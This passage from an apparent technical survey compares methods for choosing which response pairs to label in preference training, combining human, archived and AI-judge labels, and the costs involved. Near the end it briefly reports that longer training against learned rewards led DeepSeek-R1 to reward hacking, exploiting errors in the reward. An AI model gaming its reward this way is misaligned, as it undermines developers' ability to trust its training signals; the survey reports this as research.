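Zhang and colleagues found equally little benefit from APL at a fixed number of labels. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its win rates were within 0.2 points of plain online DPO's for all three 7-billion-parameter models tested. They argue that the model can be uncertain about a pair even though the user's past choices already imply which response the user would prefer. For example, a programmer's choices may show that a small gain in accuracy never makes up for a large loss of clarity.

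Their own method uses a separate model to score responses for correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning. It discards responses that are worse under every trade-off consistent with the user's past choices, then selects a pair to label on which the remaining trade-offs conflict. This raised the win rates by 1.2 to 1.7 points over online DPO. Dropping either step removed the gain, though they tested this on only one model. The method uses more information than APL, but giving APL the same scores recovered only part of the difference.

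These failures are weaker evidence about reward uncertainty than they seem, because APL doesn't measure it. The entropy of a policy's responses is high when it can phrase an answer in many ways, even if all of them are equally good. A large difference in implicit reward usually means that the policy is already confident about the order. As in reward-model training, a label has little effect if it confirms a confident prediction but a large effect if it contradicts one. Lin and colleagues use this to explain why Muldrew and colleagues' method did well in its first round on Llama-2 and later fell below random selection. At first, many confident predictions were wrong and the labels corrected them, but later most of them were right.

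### Informative labels and useful training pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer test of reward uncertainty. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote a response, an ensemble estimated each response's reward with an uncertainty bound, and a selection rule picked two responses for a language model to judge. The team then used the resulting pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

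Suppose responses X, Y and Z have estimated rewards of 2 ± 0.5, 1.8 ± 1 and −1 ± 0.5. A rule called InfoMax selects X and Y because the chance that X beats Y could be anywhere from 21% to 85%, a wider range than for any other pair. DeltaUCB, one of the team's own rules, selects the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other. That pair is Y and Z, since Y's chance of winning could be as high as 98.7%. The team's other rule, DRTS, draws plausible rewards at random from the estimates and pairs a response that ranks highest with one that ranks lowest.

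| Selection rule | Pairs it favours | Gain after DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two probably strong responses | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | Probably strong and weak | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The gains are on a scale from 0 to 1, and Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. The most uncertain pairs were clearly worse than random pairs for DPO and, within the noise, no better for the reward model. The pairs with large gaps did much better. DPO trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of them outperformed DPO trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full original dataset.

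Part of the reason is that DPO trains the policy directly on each labelled pair. At the start of training the policy equals the base model, so DPO's predicted probability is 50% for every pair, and every label has a gradient weight of 0.5 towards the chosen response. If the better response wins with probability P, the average weight towards it is 0.5P − 0.5(1 − P) = P − 0.5. On average, a pair with P = 0.95 therefore pushes the policy in the right direction nine times as strongly as one with P = 0.55. The label for a near tie may be informative about the reward but do almost nothing to improve the policy.

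This result doesn't contradict Li and Yan's argument that very unequal comparisons reveal little, because their argument concerned the information in a label. In DPO, the two aims conflict because one pair has to serve both. Asghari and colleagues' method avoids this conflict by using the uncertain pair to improve the reward model, which then selects strongly contrasting responses for the policy to train on as well.

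The result for large gaps needs some caution. Nearly all of DeltaUCB's advantage over random pairs came from two of the four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and TruthfulQA, and it did no better on instruction-following. Tang and colleagues had found that more contrast between responses barely helped when neither came from the starting policy. None of the 30 models here is the starting policy either, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to show why contrast helped this time.

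An even simpler rule casts doubt on how much the labels contributed. It always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's is better. Without any labels, this rule gave a DPO gain of 0.137. A reward model trained on the same pairs did poorly, with a gain of only 0.100. A strong contrast in quality probably helped DPO most in this experiment, and the pool of 30 models offered plenty of it. Responses drawn from a single policy, as in Oh and colleagues' experiments, are more alike, so there is less contrast to choose from.

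### Selection with real raters

Nearly all the labels in these experiments came from models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which studies control tasks such as steering a simulated hand, includes a test with crowd workers. With simulated labels that always favoured the better attempt, its active method matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks. With the crowd workers' labels, active selection did not beat random selection for any method, and no method predicted the workers' choices well.

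Noise in raters' answers reduces the information expected from a label. Suppose the ensemble members predict 10% and 90% for a pair. If the rater answers at random half the time, those probabilities become 30% and 70%, and the expected information drops from 0.53 bits to 0.12. Crowd workers may also have different preferences, which a single reward function can't represent. An ensemble trained on their combined labels may then keep selecting pairs on which people disagree.

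Research outside preference learning suggests that separating reward uncertainty from noise is not always worthwhile. In *probly* (2026), most uncertainty methods failed to beat random selection on tabular data, though ensembles clearly helped on a dataset of small images. Selecting by total uncertainty did at least as well as selecting by disagreement alone. This may be because noise is highest near the boundary between two classes, where labels also help locate the boundary.

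A developer can check whether selection works by using part of the labeling budget on random pairs, then comparing the policy trained on them with the one trained on selected pairs. The random pairs can also be used to test the reward model. Selected pairs would make it look worse than it is, because they are the hardest for it to predict. Measuring a win rate to within 5 points takes about 400 labeled comparisons, but confirming an advantage of 1 or 2 points, as in Zhang and colleagues' results, takes several thousand. With a budget of a few thousand labels, confirming such a small gain would take more labels than selection could save.

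## Combining offline labels, online labels and cheaper substitutes

Few projects depend on a single kind of feedback. A company improving its assistant may have an archive of old comparisons, a budget for some new ones, another language model that can judge pairs for a fraction of a cent each, and programs that check answers to maths problems.

### Starting from an archive

Suppose an archive holds 10,000 comparisons of A with B and none that involve C. The best policy depends on two reward differences, B minus A and C minus B. The archive is enough to estimate the first, so the developer can use all the new labels to estimate the second instead of splitting them between the two, as they would without the archive. The simplest hybrid method uses the archive as the first round of labels in the usual online loop.

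In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) analyse HPO, a version without a separate reward model. HPO differs from HyPO, which adds unlabelled samples to stored choices. In each round, the current policy and a second policy, such as a mixture of earlier ones, each answer a prompt, and a labeller picks the better answer. The policy then trains with the DPO loss on all the new pairs and on γ pairs drawn at random from the archive. A bonus favours responses that the second policy rarely produces. With γ = 0, the method uses no archived pairs and reduces to XPO.

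Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features. On the hardest problems, any purely offline or purely online method with n labels falls short of the best policy by at least a constant times d/√n. Bose and colleagues state an upper bound on HPO's shortfall that scales as √(d × d_hyb/T), where T is the number of new labels and d_hyb counts the directions in feature space that the archive barely covers. HPO therefore needs fewer labels than either source alone when d_hyb is well below d. For example, if the archive covers 90 of 100 directions, HPO needs a tenth as many new labels as a purely online method. The archive need not contain any good outputs, because comparing two poor proteins can still reveal the value of a mutation that only one of them carries.

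The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The upper bound includes a factor of R exp(2R), where R is the largest possible reward, and the lower bounds don't. At R = 1 this factor is 7.4, which corresponds to 55 times as many labels, so d_hyb would have to be below d/55 for the upper bound to fall below the lower ones. The derivation printed with the theorem also treats covered directions as contributing nothing to the sum, but with γ = T each contributes about log 2 or more. And the bound doesn't depend on how many stored labels cover a direction, although a single noisy choice can't determine the reward in that direction. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) claims only that hybrid rates lie between the offline and online ones.

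The HPO paper reports an encouraging but small experiment on a synthetic problem with 500 possible responses and 100 features. Training only on an archive of 500 comparisons produced a poor policy. HPO started from the same archive and came closer to the best policy than the offline and online alternatives, even when the archived comparisons were included in its label total.

Old labels may also be noisier than new ones. If careful raters choose C over A 73% of the time but the archive's raters did so only 60%, the archive implies a reward difference of 0.4 instead of 1. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) handles this by modelling the competence of the rater who produced the archive, and reports that its online method then uses the old choices much better than its baselines do.

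### Deciding which prompts need a real label

A trained reward model can label some new pairs itself. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble to decide which prompts to send to the oracle, the source of true labels. Each round works as follows.

1. The policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. Each of 20 reward heads votes for its favourite response. The vote entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how the votes are spread, where p is the share of votes for each response. It is 0 if the heads all agree, 0.33 if they split 18 to 2, and 0.69 if they split 10 to 10.
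3. Otsu's method, which comes from image processing, divides the prompts into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group. It picks the threshold that maximises the product of the two groups' shares and the squared difference between their means.
4. For a high-entropy prompt, the algorithm pairs the favourite of a randomly chosen head with the response whose reward gap to it varies most across the heads. The oracle labels this pair.
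5. For a low-entropy prompt, the algorithm takes the pair whose outcome the ensemble predicts most confidently, and uses the prediction as the label.

AERO skips pairs that its reward heads predict are nearly tied. The policy trains with DPO on both oracle labels and labels predicted by the heads, but the heads themselves train only on oracle labels. For the first eight rounds, AERO sends every prompt to the oracle.

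Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with three online methods. Online DPO labels two random responses per prompt. COPO, which they adapted to their setting, adds a bonus for rarely seen responses. SEA, the method most similar to AERO, also labels some pairs itself. An 8-billion-parameter reward model acted as the oracle. The table gives the number of oracle labels and the final length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge from the oracle.

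| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.1% | 8.1% | 29.7% |
| Online DPO | 12.9% (64,000) | 8.8% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| COPO | 12.5% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 38.9% (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2% (45,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3% (31,500) | 11.7% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 51–57% fewer labels than online DPO and 30–40% fewer than SEA, with win rates at least as high. Results were worse in all three runs when the share of oracle labels stayed the same but prompts were assigned to the oracle at random, so the choice of prompts matters.

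AERO's threshold, which is set by Otsu's method, is less convincing. On the smaller Llama model, sending a fixed 15% of prompts to the oracle gave a win rate of 66.2% against the starting model with 10,400 labels. AERO reached 63.8–64.6% with about 27,000 labels. This was a single run, and the difference in win rate may be chance, but the result suggests that Otsu's method sends more prompts to the oracle than necessary. The method doesn't account for what a label costs or how much it would help. It also splits every batch by that batch's own scores, so some prompts would still go to the oracle even if the heads agreed on nearly everything.

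The heads can also agree on a wrong label. When the team checked 6,381 of AERO's self-assigned labels against noise-free oracle labels, only 76.4% matched, even though these were the pairs on which the ensemble was most confident. Sending a small random share of low-entropy prompts to the oracle would expose mistakes that all the heads share. On Arena-Hard, another test with a separate judge, the 8-billion-parameter model's style-corrected score was 17.0% before any training, 17.2% after AERO and 17.7% after online DPO. These differences are within the margins of error. Nobody has yet tested AERO with human raters.

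### Why more AI labels don't remove bias

An AI judge can label far more pairs than people can, but more labels reduce only the random error, not the judge's bias. Suppose people choose C over B 62% of the time and the judge does so 50% of the time. With 10,000 AI labels, the estimate of how often people choose C is 50%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. A million labels would cut the standard error to 0.05 points but leave the estimate at 50%. Replacing 500 of the 10,000 AI labels with human labels and pooling them all raises the estimate only to 50.6%.

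A better use of the 500 human labels is to measure the judge's error. The developer has both people and the judge label the same 500 pairs, then adds the average difference to the estimate from all the AI labels. The corrected estimate is centred on 62%, with a standard error of about 2.0 points. The 500 human labels alone give a standard error of 2.2 points, so a judge this unreliable contributes little once its bias is removed. If the judge chose C 58% of the time and disagreed with people on only 5% of pairs, the standard error would be 1.1 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 1,900 of them.

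Two papers apply this correction to DPO. In *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which deals with diffusion models, the loss is

The combined loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the average loss on all pairs, computed with AI labels. The second is the average, over the human-labelled pairs, of the loss with the human label minus the loss with the AI label.

The expected value of this loss equals that of DPO with human labels on every pair, however bad the judge is. Each disagreement between a person and the judge counts heavily, to compensate for the judge's similar mistakes on pairs that nobody checked. A label is 1 if the first image wins and 0 if the second does. If people have labelled a quarter of the pairs, and for one of these the judge's label is 0 and the person's is 1, the combined loss trains towards a target of 0 + 4 × (1 − 0) = 4. At a predicted probability of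 50%, the pull towards the person's choice is then 3.5, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary label.

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on 5,000 pairs. The table gives their PickScore results. Qwen, a vision-language model, agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, while CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its caption, agreed on only about 50%.

| Training | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
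|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1,250 human labels | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| DPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen labels | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| DeDPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen labels | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| DeDPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 CLIP labels | 21.90 | 22.57 |
| DPO, 5,000 human labels | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The SDXL results seem to match the theory's predictions. Good AI labels made up for the missing human ones, and CLIP's near-random labels added nothing. But on SD 1.5, CLIP's labels helped as much as Qwen's. Labels no better than chance can't carry information about taste, so the gain there must come largely from something else, perhaps the stronger influence of the human labels. The differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

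Another experiment kept about 1,200 human labels and increased the number of AI labels. With plain DPO, PickScore peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labelled pairs and dropped to 21.69 with 98,000. With DeDPO, whose loss corrects for errors in the AI labels, the score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. Adding more AI labels therefore did no harm with DeDPO, but it brought little benefit.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar correction for language models and bounds the policy's shortfall. With N AI labels and n human labels, the main terms of the bound scale as √(1/N) and √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the AI judge and people disagree. Unlimited AI labels remove only the first term, so the second determines how many human labels a project needs. A project whose judge disagrees with people on 5% of pairs needs a quarter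 as many human labels as one whose judge disagrees on 20%.

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues imitated a biased judge by flipping 40% of the labels at random, then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. On summaries, DPO on the mixed labels won 65.0% of comparisons with reference answers, the corrected version won 78.8%, and DPO with all true labels won 80.4%. Random flips are more like noise than bias, so a dialogue experiment with an actual weak judge is more relevant. A small model provided the cheap labels and a large one stood in for people, and the two agreed on 62% of pairs. The corresponding win rates were 72.3%, 79.1% and 83.7%. The paper doesn't compare these results with DPO trained only on the fifth of pairs with true labels, so it's unclear how much the cheap labels contributed.

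The correction works only for the kinds of output that people have checked. If the human labels come from an older model's responses, Xia and colleagues reweight each pair by how likely the current generator is to produce it, relative to the older model. These weights can vary enormously for long texts, so having people label a random sample of the latest outputs is safer. The judge also shouldn't have been trained on the human labels used to correct it. Pham and colleagues point out that the judge would then fit those labels, and its measured error would shrink towards zero while its errors on other pairs remained.

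The same approach works with a simulator and laboratory measurements. Suppose a simulator overrates one family of proteins by 0.5 on average, with a further random error of about 0.3 per protein. Simulating more proteins from that family won't reveal the 0.5 error. Measuring 100 of them in the laboratory gives the average error to within about 0.03, and the developer can subtract it from every simulated score in the family. Scores for families that the laboratory hasn't measured stay uncorrected.

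### Mixing verifier scores with a reward model

Suppose an assistant is trained both to solve maths problems, which a verifier can score, and to write letters, which need a reward model. The two scores are on different scales. The verifier gives 0 or 1, while the reward model might typically score a good letter 3 points above a poor one. At α = 0.25, the KL-penalised solution multiplies the base model's odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by exp(4), or about 55, and its odds of a good letter over a poor one by exp(12), or about 160,000. The policy would therefore move furthest from the base model on the letter prompts, where the reward is least reliable. Dividing the reward model's scores by 3, or using α = 0.75 for the letter prompts, removes the imbalance.

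GRPO's standardisation within each group also puts the scores on one scale, but the balance between the two kinds of prompt then changes during training. Suppose half of the prompts are maths problems, with eight answers to each, and the other half ask for letters. When the policy's success rate on the maths is 25%, about 10% of the maths groups have identical scores and give no signal, so the letters supply 53% of the useful groups. At a success rate of 95%, about 66% of the maths groups give no signal, and the letters' share rises to 75% even though the mix of prompts is the same. The reward model's influence on training therefore grows, which increases the risk of overoptimisation. A developer can counter this by substituting harder maths problems for those the policy has mastered.

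DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, was trained with both known rewards and rewards learned from preferences in its last stage of RL. The team used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because they found that longer training against them led to reward hacking, in which the model exploits errors in the reward.

Scaling is harder when both scores apply to the same answer, such as a solution that should be correct and clearly written. If each score is standardised separately and the two are added, the weight on correctness depends on the problem's difficulty. When four of eight answers are right, a wrong answer needs a clarity score 2 standard deviations higher to match a right one. When only one is right, it needs about 3. A fixed weight avoids this and can be estimated from human choices. If people choose a correct answer over a wrong one 88% of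 the time when the wrong one's clarity score is a point higher, the Bradley–Terry model puts the correct answer's total score 2 points ahead, so correctness adds 3 points.

Alternatively, the developer can give the clarity reward only to answers that pass the verifier. If the clarity reward is never negative, a wrong answer then can't outscore a right one through style. However, the policy learns nothing about clarity from problems it can't solve, and a correct answer that the verifier rejects by mistake gets neither reward.

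### When fewer labels cost more

Asghari and colleagues reduced the number of labels tenfold in simulation, from 200,000 to 20,000. At $1 a label, that would save $180,000. Sampling wouldn't necessarily add to the cost. Their online method draws 32 responses per label, for a total of 640,000, while the offline version draws two per label and two more per prompt when it trains the policy, for a total of 800,000.

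To be cautious, the calculation below still includes the full cost of sampling for the online method and no sampling cost for the offline method. The prices are assumptions.

- Sampling 640,000 responses at about 0.3 cents each costs $2,000.
- Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. If raters need an hour per batch, the run lasts 13 days, and keeping eight graphics processors reserved at $4 an hour each costs $10,000.
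- Building and supervising a live labelling system costs $24,000.

The online method costs an extra $36,000 and saves 180,000 labels, so it breaks even at 20 cents per label. If labels cost less than that, the online method is more expensive overall. The table shows how the break-even price changes with the assumptions.

| Case | Labels saved | Extra cost | Break-even price | Net saving at $1 a label |
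|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold reduction, one run | 180,000 | $36,000 | $0.20 | $144,000 |
| Tenfold reduction, three runs | 140,000 | $60,000 | $0.43 | $80,000 |
| Twofold reduction, one run | 100,000 | $84,000 | $0.84 | $16,000 |
| Tenfold reduction, one batch a day | 180,000 | $266,000 | $1.48 | −$86,000 |

A developer can reuse an offline archive to try any number of settings. An online run with new settings produces different outputs, so each run in the table needs 20,000 new labels. After ten runs, online training no longer saves any labels compared with using the offline archive. Treating the first run's labels as an archive for the next, as in hybrid training, would reduce the number of new labels needed.

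In the last case, waiting accounts for $240,000 of the extra cost. The developer could release the processors between batches or collect larger batches, but 313 daily rounds would still take most of a year. Two hundred raters working in parallel could finish the offline labels within days.

For a project that already collects labels online, the calculation for AERO is much simpler. Over three runs on the smaller Llama model, AERO took about 160 processor-hours and online DPO about 67, but AERO used 110,200 fewer labels. At $4 an hour, the extra computing costs $372, so AERO breaks even at about a third of a cent per label. It would easily pay for itself with human raters, but not with an AI judge at an assumed tenth of a cent per label. At that price, 200,000 AI labels cost $200, and the money is better spent on a few hundred human labels to measure the judge's bias.
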